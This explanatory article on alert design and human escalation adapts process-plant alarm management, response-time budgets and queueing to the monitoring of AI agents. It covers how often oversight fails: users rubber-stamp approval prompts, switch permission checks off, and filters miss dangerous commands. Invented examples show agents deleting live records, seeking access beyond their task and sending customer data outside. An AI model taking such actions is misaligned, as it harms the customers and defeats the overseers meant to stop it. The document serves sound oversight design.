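# Escalating problems from automated systems to people: what an alert should say and how long to allow for a response

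## The steps between an alert and a human action

Automated systems do much of the routine work in chemical plants, nuclear power stations, aircraft, hospitals and financial markets, and AI agents now write and run code for hours at a time. Sooner or later, each of these systems meets a problem that its designers did not want it to handle alone, such as a pressure outside the normal range or an order to sell a hundred times more shares than usual. It then sends a message to a person, who has to work out what is wrong and act before harm follows. This is called escalation, as is one person passing the problem to another with more authority or knowledge. Whether escalation works depends on what the message contains and how much time the person has to respond. Much of the vocabulary for describing alerts and response times comes from refineries and chemical plants, where operators in a control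 room watch over equipment that mostly runs itself.

### Supervisors and alarms

In supervisory control, a machine does the work while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning the automatic work, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. He doubted that any single model could describe the whole job because, like a manager's, it draws on attention, memory, communication and decision-making. When an alert arrives, the supervisor may be planning tomorrow's production or reprogramming another machine, and has to switch to diagnosing a problem they didn't see begin.

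The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body for control engineers, defines an alarm as a sound or visible sign that alerts the operator to "an equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response". Dunn and Sands (2020), the two engineers who chair the committee behind ISA's alarm standard, give this definition in *How to achieve an effective and efficient alarm management program*. The standard, ISA-18.2, covers every alarm that reaches an operator through a plant's control system. It was first published in 2009, and the revised edition is *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (ISA, 2016).

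The safety consultancy exida's guide *Alarm Management* explains what each phrase of the definition excludes. A limit that only writes a line in a log is not an alarm, because nobody sees or hears it. A notice to a manager or a maintenance technician is not an alarm either, because the operator is the one who has to act. A pump that stops when it should is a normal condition, so it should not trigger an alarm. There should also be no alarm if the operator doesn't need to respond. Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* quotes the definition without the word "timely", which omits an important requirement: nobody can decide whether a message deserves to be an alarm without knowing how soon someone must answer it. Plants therefore review every candidate alarm, a process they call rationalization, and record each alarm's cause, its consequence, the right corrective action and the time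 available to respond.

Outside process plants, a message telling a person that something abnormal needs a timely response is usually called an "alert". Inside them, the word can mean something different. In an interview in Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*, Nicholas Sands reserves "alert" for a lesser notice, which he would display separately from the alarms.

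### From the first fault to the confirmed stop

Responding to a problem takes several steps, and each can run late for different reasons. The problem starts, an instrument or a monitoring program detects it, and the alert goes out. A person notices the alert, acknowledges it, understands it, decides what to do and gives a command. Someone then confirms that the dangerous activity has ended. After a tank overflows, people often begin by asking whether the operator got an alarm. That question treats all these steps as one, and Chemical Processing's *Delve Deeper Into Level Overflow Incidents* (2021) objects that it turns attention straight to human error.

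Detection time runs from the start of the problem to the sending of the alert. A broken sensor can extend it indefinitely, but designers also lengthen it on purpose with delay timers, which hold an alarm back until the abnormal reading has lasted a while. The timers suppress alarms from readings that flicker across a limit. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) passes on recommended starting values of 15 seconds for flow and pressure and 60 seconds for level and temperature. Sands points out that a plant can gain time by using faster instruments or by setting the limit closer to normal operation, but that a limit set too close produces nuisance alarms from harmless noise. Detection time is easily confused with human response time because *Alarm Response Time*, a glossary entry from the British equipment users' association EEMUA, uses that term for the time between the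 process becoming abnormal and the start of the alarm.

Next, the alert has to go out. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, notes that it may not if someone has disabled the alarm, suppressed it, or shelved it, which means hiding it for a set period. Sands describes operators who shelve an alarm for eight hours, so that it never appears during their shift.

Then the person must notice the alert. They may be away from the screen, asleep if they are on call, or so absorbed in one fault that they miss the signs of another. Todd Stauffer, Nicholas Sands and David Strobhar call this last problem attention tunneling (Chemical Engineering Progress, 2017).

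Acknowledgement, usually a click or a key press, signals that a person has seen the alert. Because it is easy to log, people are tempted to treat it as the response. Stauffer and VanCamp (2009), in *Make some Alarming Moves*, took a 20-minute sample of a control room in which the operators acknowledged all eight new alarms and acted on two. The sample is tiny, and the other six alarms may have needed no action, but nobody could tell from the acknowledgement log whether they did. A person may also receive an alarm without acknowledging it. The magazine Chemical Engineering describes a monitoring company whose engineer saw that an alarm had gone unacknowledged and telephoned the client. The maintenance worker there had received the alarm but had no procedure for responding.

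Understanding takes longest when the alert contradicts what the person already believes. *Operating Methods*, a chapter of the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, gives the example of a high-level alarm on a storage tank that the operator believes is empty. The operator ignores the alarm and sends for the instrument technician. By the time the technician arrives, the tank is overflowing because someone left a valve open and liquid meant for another tank flowed into it. The alarm sounds without delay and the operator notices it at once, but the response is late because the operator doesn't believe it.

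A person who understands the problem may still hesitate to act, especially when the safe choice has serious drawbacks. The *Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines* (2023), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Electric Power Research Institute, compare two ways a fire in a nuclear plant can drive operators from the main control room to a back-up panel. In one, smoke and heat make the room uninhabitable, so the crew has to leave. In the other, the room stays comfortable while the fire destroys the cables that the controls depend on. Nothing then forces the crew to leave, and it can decide to do so too late. Needing a second person's agreement adds further delay, as does doubt about who has the authority to stop the system.

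Response time runs from the alert to the command, and stopping time runs from the command to the confirmed end of the dangerous activity. Confirmation matters because valves stick and pumps keep running. Sands ranks the failure of a shutdown device among the highest-priority alarms a plant can have. He recalls an incident in which the automatic safety system failed and the staff were lucky to have time to close another valve. In the nuclear case, the actions after the decision include walking to the panel, transferring control to it, talking to colleagues at other stations and checking that each action worked.

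An article in Chemical Engineering Progress, drawing on a study of 11 vessel overflows, places most failures in detection and diagnosis. It finds that operators much less often know what to do and then do something else, although people tend to blame the last step, such as using the wrong switch or valve. Eleven accidents of one type in one industry are too few and too similar to establish the proportions for aircraft or software. exida's *When Good Alarms Go Bad* (2018), also a review of incidents, traces some of the causes further back, to the design and maintenance of the alarms.

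Safety analysts typically assume that an operator's response to an alarm has a 90% chance of success, provided that the action is simple and the signs are clear. A long chain of steps makes that rate harder to reach. After the problem starts, seven steps must succeed: detecting, sending, noticing, understanding, deciding, commanding and stopping. This count excludes acknowledgement, which prevents no harm by itself. If the steps fail independently, each must succeed about 98.5% of the time for the whole chain to reach 90%.

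### The time budget

Three of the quantities above fix how long the person has. The harm deadline is the time from the start of the problem to the last moment at which the harm can still be prevented; the dangerous activity must have ended by then. The machinery uses up part of that time at each end, and the intervention window is what remains for the person:

intervention window = harm deadline − detection time − stopping time

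An escalation succeeds if the response time fits inside the window.

Take an invented case. A software agent that maintains a company's databases begins, by mistake, to delete live customer records. Fifteen minutes later a scheduled backup will overwrite the last good copy, and from then on the loss is permanent. A monitoring program needs 2 minutes to detect the deletions and send an alert, and halting the agent on every machine takes 1 minute. The window is 15 − 2 − 1 = 12 minutes, so the on-call engineer must give the stop command by minute 14. One night might go like this:

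| Minute | Event | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent starts deleting records | Detection time begins |
| 2 | The monitor sends the alert | Detection time ends (2 minutes); response time begins |
| 5 | The engineer wakes and sees her phone | |
| 6 | She acknowledges the alert | |
| 11 | She understands which job is deleting what | |
| 12 | She gives the stop command | Response time ends (10 minutes); stopping time begins |
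| 13 | The log confirms that the deletions have ended | Stopping time ends (1 minute) |
| 15 | The backup overwrites the last good copy | Harm deadline |

She had 2 minutes to spare. If the monitor had taken 4 minutes instead of 2, she would have had only 10 minutes to respond, and the same response would have used all of them. She might be slower on another night, so a designer needs the spread of response times, including the slow ones, rather than a single figure.

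The nuclear guidance uses the same subtraction. Analysts first calculate the time until irreversible damage, such as damage to the reactor core. They then subtract the delay before the instruments show enough for anyone to recognise the situation, and the time the crew needs to act at the back-up panel. The remainder is the time available for deciding. Analysts separately estimate how long the decision will take and compare the two. This step is easy to skip, but without it people treat the time available as a forecast of how long the decision will take.

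The harm deadline usually has to come from a study of the hazard. In one analysis published by the NRC, engineers simulated accidents in a two-loop pressurized water reactor to find the latest time at which an operator could start an emergency system by hand and still meet the safety criteria. Other fields have no such clear limit. A faulty trading program, for example, loses money every second, so somebody has to choose how large a loss counts as the harm before there is a deadline to subtract from.

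Process safety time, the time between the initiating event and the hazardous event, is process engineers' near equivalent of the harm deadline. exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009) mentions a company that refuses to count an alarm as a layer of protection if its process safety time is under 10 minutes. The rule is simple to apply, but it tests the total time and not the part available to the operator. If a fault has a process safety time of 11 minutes, detection takes 3 minutes and the plant needs 4 to settle after the correction, the alarm passes the test but the operator has 4 minutes to respond.

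### Why wording and timing belong together

It is hard for separate teams to set an alert's text and its time limit, because the text affects how long a person needs to respond. In the invented case, the engineer spent 5 of her 10 minutes understanding the problem. If the alert had contained only an error code, she might have spent 9 minutes searching the logs and sent the command at minute 16, after the backup had run. If it had named the job, the records and the time of the backup, she might have needed only 2 minutes to understand the problem and stopped the agent with 5 minutes to spare. These differences come from the alert's text, since the monitor and the stopping mechanism are the same in all three versions.

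Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, defined situation awareness in a 1995 paper. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* lists her three levels as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will probably happen next. The engineer perceives that her phone shows an alert about a database job, comprehends that the job is deleting live records, and projects that the backup will make the loss permanent at minute 15. An error code helps only with the first level, so she has to work out the other two herself while half awake. She needs the third to know that she must act now and can investigate afterwards. Plants try to shorten this work with alarm response procedures, which are short notes on the likely cause and the right action, and Siemens advises showing them on the operator's screen. Such notes plausibly speed up diagnosis, though a vendor's paper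 is weak evidence that they do.

The window also limits how much a person can read. Twelve minutes is enough for a paragraph of explanation and a look at the logs. In 20 seconds, a person can take in a few words and perhaps carry out one rehearsed action, and each extra sentence leaves less time to act. A designer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the window before writing the alert, and should update it whenever detection or stopping becomes slower. Sometimes even the shortest alert would take too long to read, understand and act on. The system then needs a default action that it takes by itself if no one responds.

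## Limiting alerts to what people can handle

The engineer in the invented case had only one alert to handle. If another job had woken her at minute 1 and kept her busy for 10 minutes, she would have turned to the deletions at minute 11 instead of minute 5. Her stop command would then have come at minute 18, three minutes after the backup destroyed the last good copy, even though the alert and her skill were the same. Operators in real control rooms have had to handle far more alerts. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, reports that operators routinely ignored the alarms at an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in September 1998. They received 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident.

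Every alert a designer adds can delay the response to all the others, so each one needs a good reason to exist.

### Deciding which events may interrupt a person

Process plants decide this through rationalization, in which a team of operators and engineers asks the same questions about every candidate alarm.

The team first asks whether the condition is abnormal. Siemens reports that in many control rooms, more than half of the standing alarms (those that stay on the screen) come from pumps, fans and other motors that aren't running, but a motor may be off because nobody needs it.

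Then the team asks what the operator should do. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, lists the principle that every alarm should have a defined response. If the team's best answer is "keep an eye on it", the event belongs on a display that the operator can consult at any time.

The third question is what happens if nobody acts. Teams easily exaggerate the consequences, so VanCamp (2016), in *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, advises them to consider only the direct one. If a team imagines that the operator's action fails, then the protective system fails, then the next person makes a mistake, it will rate nearly everything as critical.

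The team also estimates how much time the operator has to respond. An event that can wait a week should go into a maintenance queue, and one that leaves only a few seconds needs an automatic response.

The most common way to set an alarm's priority is a grid with the severity of the consequence on one side and the time available to respond on the other, according to the US National Institutes of Health's bulletin *Alarm Management* (2022). Operators use priority to decide which of several alarms to handle first. VanCamp warns against using it for anything else, such as marking which alarms concern the environment. Dunn and Sands use a separate classification for that, which determines how the plant tests each alarm and trains people for it.

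Finally, the team looks for duplicate alarms. A pump that stops unexpectedly can set off separate alarms for the pump, low flow and low pressure, although the operator has only one problem to solve.

The same questions work outside process plants. For the company with the database agents, the answers might look like this:

| Event | What a person should do | If nobody acts | Time for a person | Result |
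|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent finishes its nightly job | Nothing | Nothing | – | Log entry |
| A query fails, and the agent's retry succeeds | Nothing | Nothing | – | Log entry |
| A disk will be full in nine days | Add storage | Jobs stop | 9 days | Task for working hours |
| An agent requests access to a table outside its task | Grant or refuse it | The job finishes late | 4 hours | Low-priority alert |
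| An agent deletes live customer records | Stop the agent | Permanent loss | 12 minutes | High-priority alert |
| The number of customer records falls sharply | Stop the agent | Permanent loss | 12 minutes | Duplicate of the alert above |
| An agent starts sending customer records to an outside address | Nothing in time | A leak | Seconds | Automatic block |

Plants store the answers in a master alarm database, which also supplies the written response procedure for each alarm. Siemens describes engineers who are afraid to remove an old alarm because they assume somebody had a reason for adding it. With the database, they can look up the reason and judge whether it still holds.

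Dunn and Sands estimate the work of reviewing alarms at a fictional company with three similar plants and about 4,500 alarms at each. They allow two weeks of meetings for the first plant and three days of review for the others, and expect the company to add or remove about 2,250 alarms and change the priority or limit of about 3,700. These figures are two specialists' estimates rather than measurements, but they show the scale of the job. One reason for so many changes is that alarms are easy to switch on. A single instrument can come with six or more, and Siemens finds that too many projects enable them all at default limits.

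Plants can reduce the load without removing any alarms. Siemens cites a study in which delay timers, combined with other changes to the settings, cut operators' alarm load by 45–90%. Plants can also make alarms depend on the state of the equipment, so that a low-flow alarm stays silent when the operator already knows the pump has stopped.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

Rationalization means judging each alarm separately, but a hundred well-justified alarms can still arrive in the same ten minutes. The process industries therefore also set targets for the total number of alarms. These targets come from the British guideline EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2, and IEC 62682, an international standard that differs only slightly from ISA's. VanCamp gives a typical set of targets and the limits at which a site would take action, though each site chooses its own limits.

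| Measure, for one operator | Target | Take action at |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1–2 | Over 3 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 | Over 10 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Low-priority share | About 80% | Under 50% |
| Medium-priority share | About 15% | Over 25% |
| High-priority share | About 5% | Over 15% |
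| Share from the ten most frequent alarms | Under 1–5% | Over 20% |

Under EEMUA 191, an alarm flood starts with a 10-minute period that has more than 10 new alarms and lasts until a 10-minute period has fewer than five. Floods need their own measure because they don't show up in an average. In one of VanCamp's examples, a plant averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, somewhat above the target, but the rate was 100.7 an hour during floods and 7.9 at other times.

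EEMUA's own scale is a little stricter. Reising and Montgomery (2005) reproduce it from the 1999 edition in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*. In steady operation, less than one alarm per 10 minutes is very likely acceptable, one to two is manageable, and more than 10 is very likely unacceptable. In the 10 minutes after a major upset, up to 10 alarms should be manageable, while more than 100 will probably make the operator abandon the alarm system. EEMUA published a fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, in 2024, and a plant should check its targets against it.

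VanCamp, who sits on the ISA-18.2 committee and works for a control-system vendor, writes that these numbers rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees and need more research into human performance. Reising and two colleagues have done some of that research. They watched video recordings of operators handling upsets in realistic simulators and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds. Earlier work on mental workload suggested keeping people busy for no more than 80% of the time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives about a minute per alarm, or 10 alarms in 10 minutes, which matches EEMUA's limit for an upset.

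Louisiana State University tested how many alarms an operator can handle, for a consortium of operating companies and automation vendors. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes two experiments, the first of which had students run a simulated pipeline and gave them 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in 10 minutes. Their response time was the same at every rate up to 10 and significantly longer at 20. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, calls the drop in performance between 10 and 20 severe, and a 2015 journal article with the same title recommends no more than one alarm a minute.

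The second experiment, reported in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp, 2011), tested 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators. They worked for an hour at 15 to 30 alarms per 10 minutes. They took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. The highest rate allowed only 20 seconds per alarm, so a queue formed. The operators kept up with the high- and medium-priority alarms by giving less time to the low-priority ones.

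Chemical Processing concludes from the professionals' speed that 10 alarms in 10 minutes is a cautious limit. But the participants had nothing else to do. Real operators also telephone colleagues, adjust the process and fill in records, which may partly explain the 49 seconds found in the simulator study. According to Chemical Engineering, operators can handle 10 alarms in 10 minutes only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple.

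Many plants miss the targets anyway. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles, and about a third averaged less than one alarm per 10 minutes. Only two came close to meeting the limit for upsets, and they may just have had a quiet month. Twenty-four had at least one 10-minute period with more than 100 alarms. Typical consoles probably do worse, since the companies mostly supplied data from their better ones.

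Companies in that study complained that the targets don't account for context, such as the size of the plant and how much of it runs automatically. The complaint matters even more outside process plants, because the targets are based on the number of alarms, and refinery alarms are usually quick to handle. Twelve refinery alarms in an hour, at 49 seconds each, take about 10 minutes, but twelve alerts about a software agent would take two hours if each required 10 minutes of reading logs. Designers in other fields should base the acceptable number of alerts on how many minutes of work each one creates.

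### Why most alerts about rare problems are false

Even an accurate monitor can produce more work than people can do. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 contain a real problem. A monitor that catches 90% of the real problems and raises a false alert on 0.1% of the harmless runs would produce 9 real alerts and about 100 false ones each day.

The monitor catches 9 of the 10 problems. There are 99,990 harmless runs, and 0.1% of them is about 100. The company therefore gets 109 alerts a day, of which 9 are real. The share of alerts that turn out to be real is the positive predictive value:

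positive predictive value = real problems caught ÷ all alerts = 9 ÷ 109 ≈ 8%

If a person needs 10 minutes for each alert, the day's alerts take 1,090 minutes, or about 18 hours. Nearly 17 of those hours go on harmless runs. Changing the monitor's accuracy has these effects:

| Problems caught | False alerts per harmless run | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
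| 90% | 0.1% | 109 | 8% | 18 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 110 | 9% | 18 |
| 90% | 0.05% | 59 | 15% | 10 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 19 | 47% | 3 |

Catching every real problem barely changes the share of alerts that are real, because there are so few real problems. Cutting false alerts to a tenth raises that share nearly sixfold.

The company could also watch fewer runs. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) recommends matching the monitoring of AI agents to the risk of each deployment. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 runs touch live customer data and contain 8 of the 10 problems. If the company applies the original monitor only to those runs, it gets about 17 alerts a day, of which 7 are real, and reviewing them takes less than 3 hours. But it gets no alerts about the other two problems, so this makes sense only if problems outside the risky group do little damage.

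Shortening the 10 minutes instead is hard, and Srikumar and Nguyen explain why using the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients. When a monitor flags a possible violation, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or a discriminatory one, which takes both knowledge of banking and practice in sorting alerts. They compare this with computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones.

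### How people respond to frequent alerts

At a positive predictive value of 8%, someone who dismisses every alert without reading it is right 92% of the time. People learn this from experience. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues cite the view that after false alarms, a person's first reaction to the next alarm is to suspect that it is false too, and that this distrust grows with each further false alarm, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. The operator in the last section, who sent for a technician while the tank overflowed, reasoned in the same way.

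Human factors researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work while there is no alert. False alerts mainly reduce compliance. Missed problems mainly reduce reliance, because people who no longer trust the monitor to alert them start checking the system themselves. Designers should therefore look at false alerts first if operators respond slowly, and look for problems the monitor missed if operators constantly check displays.

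A high proportion of irrelevant messages does not always cause a cry-wolf effect. Stanton and colleagues asked 45 people to pick out target alarms from a scrolling list while also doing a second task. The targets made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages, and a new message came every 1, 4 or 8 seconds. The share of targets did not significantly affect how well people detected them, but people performed worse at one message a second than at the two slower rates, which did not differ from each other.

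The experiment had only five people in each of its nine groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants also knew exactly which messages were targets and only had to find them. They didn't have to decide whether to believe a message, as an operator does, and that is the part of the problem that matters most for trust, so the result is better evidence about pace than about false alarms.

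Alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with too many alerts, appears more directly in data on approval prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% by August 2026. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they don't approve everything. A high approval rate also cannot show that people have stopped reading, because a careful user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

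Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which Anthropic offers as a replacement for the prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

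The comparison comes from the company that sells the classifier, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose own database is at stake may read more carefully. These doubts apply mainly to the overall 13.6%, and less to the fall from 17% to 5%, because all the testers had equally little at stake. They may also have been tired by then. A designer who wants careful answers would still do well to assume that the fiftieth prompt gets much less attention than the first.

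People also find ways to stop the interruptions. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from another Anthropic study that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Experienced users may have good reason to trust the agent, but designers can't count on prompts as a safeguard in sessions where nobody sees them.

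### One person watching many systems

Companies rarely assign one person to each agent, so they need to know how many agents one person can supervise. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied people controlling robots, called this number fan-out. It depends on how long a robot can work unattended before it needs help, and on how long the person then spends helping it:

fan-out = (unattended time + helping time) ÷ helping time

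If an agent runs for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 60 ÷ 10 = 6. In a perfect rotation, the person helps each of six agents in turn and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

Two agents may need help at the same moment, so one has to wait. In their work on uncrewed aircraft, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added this waiting time to the time a person spends helping each aircraft. They also added the time lost when the person hasn't noticed that an aircraft needs help. If each agent in the example waits an average of 15 minutes before the person turns to it, the fan-out falls to 50 ÷ (10 + 15) + 1 = 3.

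Queueing theory shows how the waiting grows. Assume that alerts arrive at random, that one person handles them in order, and that a case takes 10 minutes on average, with many short cases and a few long ones. (Mathematically, the lengths follow an exponential distribution.) Then:

average wait = average case length × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

The busy share is the proportion of the person's time that the alerts take up.

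| Busy share | Alerts per hour | Average wait before the person starts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 4.8 | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 5.4 | 90 minutes |

Going from 4.8 to 5.4 alerts an hour adds one alert every 100 minutes but more than doubles the average wait, because the person has so little free time that a queue takes hours to clear. A manager who sees staff busy 90% of the time may think the team is the right size, even though the average alert waits an hour and a half. Much of the wait arises because alerts arrive at random times and some cases take longer than others. If every case took exactly 10 minutes, the waits would be half as long, though they would grow just as steeply. All of this waiting uses up time in the intervention window before anyone has read the alert.

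If one person is on duty at all times, the 109 alerts in the earlier example take up 76% of that person's time, and the average wait is 31 minutes, far too long for a 12-minute window. Adding a second person to take alerts from the same queue would cut the average wait to under 2 minutes. Reducing false alerts to 0.05% would instead keep a single person busy 41% of the time and cut the average wait to 7 minutes.

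Priorities shorten the wait for the most urgent alerts, provided that few alerts have high priority. Suppose the person who is busy 80% of the time receives alerts in the recommended split of 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high. If she finishes each case before taking the highest-priority alert waiting, high-priority alerts wait 8 minutes on average and low-priority ones 48 minutes. If 90% of alerts were marked high, those alerts would wait 29 minutes on average. With 5% marked high, letting them interrupt a case in progress cuts their average wait to about 25 seconds. When the response window is short, permission to interrupt therefore helps more than a place at the front of the queue.

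These figures assume that alerts arrive independently, which fails when the load matters most. If a shared password expires, every agent that uses it may fail within the same minute. The formula then greatly underestimates the wait, and the designer has to plan for these bursts, for example by combining all the failures into one alert.

### When filtering removes a real problem

Every method so far for reducing alerts can also remove one that somebody needed. Dunn and Sands report that one of them has seen serious incidents after a well-known consultancy "rationalized critical alarms out of existence". Automated filters carry the same risk. Anthropic's classifier runs a fast check that errs towards blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. The second stage cut false alarms on ordinary commands from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions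 missed from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases. That set is small, and 17% of it is about nine cases, but any stricter filter would be expected to miss more.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what happens to the alerts that get through. In Claude Code, a blocked command goes back to the agent, which usually finds another way, and the user takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Suppose instead that a person had to spend 10 minutes reviewing each alert, and that the same error rates held for 100,000 runs a day, 10 of them with real problems. The first stage alone would send about 8,500 alerts a day, which would take about 1,400 hours to review. Both stages together would send about 410, which would take 68 hours, but they would catch one fewer real problem a day.

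The extra problem is caught only if the reviewer recognises it among 8,500 alerts. The lenient filter passes on 93.4% of real problems and the strict one 83%. Since 83 ÷ 93.4 is about 0.89, the strict filter prevents more harm once the extra load makes reviewers more than about 11% less likely to act correctly on a real alert. Anthropic's testers became about 70% less likely to refuse a dangerous command over a single session. Their task was different, but 70% is far enough above 11% to make the strict filter the better choice here.

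A low positive predictive value is acceptable for a few kinds of event with very grave consequences, as long as those alerts remain rare. Suppose a false alert takes 10 minutes to check, and missing a disaster is as bad as losing 500 hours of work. If someone is free to read it, a single alert is worth sending even when the chance that it is real is only one in 3,000. But checking 3,000 such alerts also takes 500 hours, and it delays every other alert in the queue.

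Cutting alarms may remove useful information, even when the alarms seem irrelevant. In an experiment by Sanquist and Fujita, described by Stanton and colleagues, a new display cut the number of alarms by 80%, but operators took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control. Another study of automatic alarm reduction found no improvement in performance. Stanton and colleagues suggest that operators use the apparently redundant alarms to follow what the plant is doing, and have to search for that information when the alarms are gone. The display in the first experiment also changed in other ways, so the reduction in alarms may not have caused the operators' difficulties. Still, the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) reports that companies struggle to keep operators aware of the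 plant while meeting EEMUA 191, which can mean cutting alarms to about a tenth of their original number.

This is a reason to keep events that fail the test for an alert on a display or in a searchable log, where people can look at them when they want to without being interrupted. In the table of database events, the fall in the number of customer records repeats the alert about deletions. Removing this second alert would leave no sign of the problem if the monitor for deletions broke down. The company should instead suppress it only while the first alert is active, so that the engineer normally gets one message and still gets one when the first monitor fails.

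## Writing the alert

At 03:02 the engineer's phone might show "anomaly 0.97, class 4, run 8841". The people who built the monitor could understand that immediately, but she would have to look up class 4 in a manual, find run 8841 in the scheduler and remember that a backup runs at 03:15, all within her 12 minutes.

Process plants, airlines, public warning services and hospitals have each worked out what to tell a person who must act soon on a problem they didn't see begin. Their practices overlap enough to provide eight fields for a high-impact alert, meaning one where a late response causes serious harm.

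### What other industries pass on

Process plants have the most detailed model for what an alert should say. ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 require them to keep alarm response procedures easily accessible to operators. According to exida, a procedure typically includes the alarm's tag name, description, type, limit and class, the potential causes, the consequence of inaction, the operator's action and the allowable response time. Because this text comes from alarm rationalization, a new operator can learn from it what the plant's most experienced operators would do.

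A note written months in advance has gaps, however. It lists possible causes but cannot identify tonight's, and it gives the time allowed, such as 10 minutes, without the deadline. Operators fill these gaps from the displays around them, and they know the alarm is theirs to handle. An engineer at home has only her phone, so her alert also needs the current measurements, the state of the system and the name of the person in charge.

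Aviation adds a way to convey urgency in one word. The US certification rule for airliners, 14 CFR 25.1322, sorts cockpit alerts into three levels:

| Level | The crew must know | The crew must act |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately |
| Caution | Immediately | Later |
| Advisory | In due course | Possibly, later |

Warnings are red and cautions are amber or yellow, and both must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. These levels depend only on urgency, unlike a plant's priority grid, which combines severity with time. "Warning" therefore always means that the crew should act at once. The rule also requires each alert to give the crew enough information to identify the condition and determine the right action, if there is one. A label such as "Class 4" doesn't give that information to a reader who hasn't memorised the classes.

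Research on public warnings covers readers who have no training and no display to check. Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed more than 200 studies in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (1990) and found that people who hear a warning still have to understand it, believe it, decide that it applies to them and choose what to do. People usually look for confirmation first. Mileti and Sorensen recommended that a warning state the hazard, the location, the time available, the protective action and the source. In *Disaster Warnings in Your Pocket* (2016), Bean and colleagues showed people mock phone alerts about a nuclear explosion. Readers often found the short messages confusing, hard to believe and impersonal, and later experiments tested whether more detailed messages work better.

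Mileti and Sorensen also advised officials to word a warning with certainty, even when the hazard is uncertain. A writer can mostly follow this advice and still be honest about what is unknown by being definite about the action and open about any doubt over the cause: "Stop the run now. We do not yet know why it is deleting records."

Hospitals provide the best evidence that a fixed structure prevents harm. I-PASS is a method for handing patients over at the end of a shift to a doctor who may never have met them. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) tested I-PASS in nine North American children's hospitals by comparing 10,740 admissions from before and after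 each hospital introduced the programme.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The small change in unpreventable harm, which handovers cannot affect, was not statistically significant, as one would expect if better handovers caused the improvement. The spoken handover took about as long as before, 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4.

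The study had no comparison hospitals over the same period, and only six of the nine hospitals improved significantly when analysed individually. The programme also included training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the effect of the structure alone is unknown. A handover is also a conversation between two people who are awake and expecting it. The results support giving urgent information in a fixed order but don't show that any particular order suits an alert.

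One part of I-PASS, having the receiver repeat the message back, does transfer easily to alerts. It reveals a misunderstanding while the sender is still there to correct it, which a click on "acknowledge" cannot do. Replacing that button with two, "I am stopping run 8841" and "This deletion is planned", would make the engineer state what she has understood.

### The eight fields in reading order

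| Field | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| 1. What happened and where | To know whether to drop everything else, and which system to look at |
| 2. What was observed and what is inferred | To judge how far to believe the alert |
| 3. The consequence of doing nothing | To weigh the problem against the cost of acting |
| 4. The deadline, as a clock time | To know how long she can spend checking |
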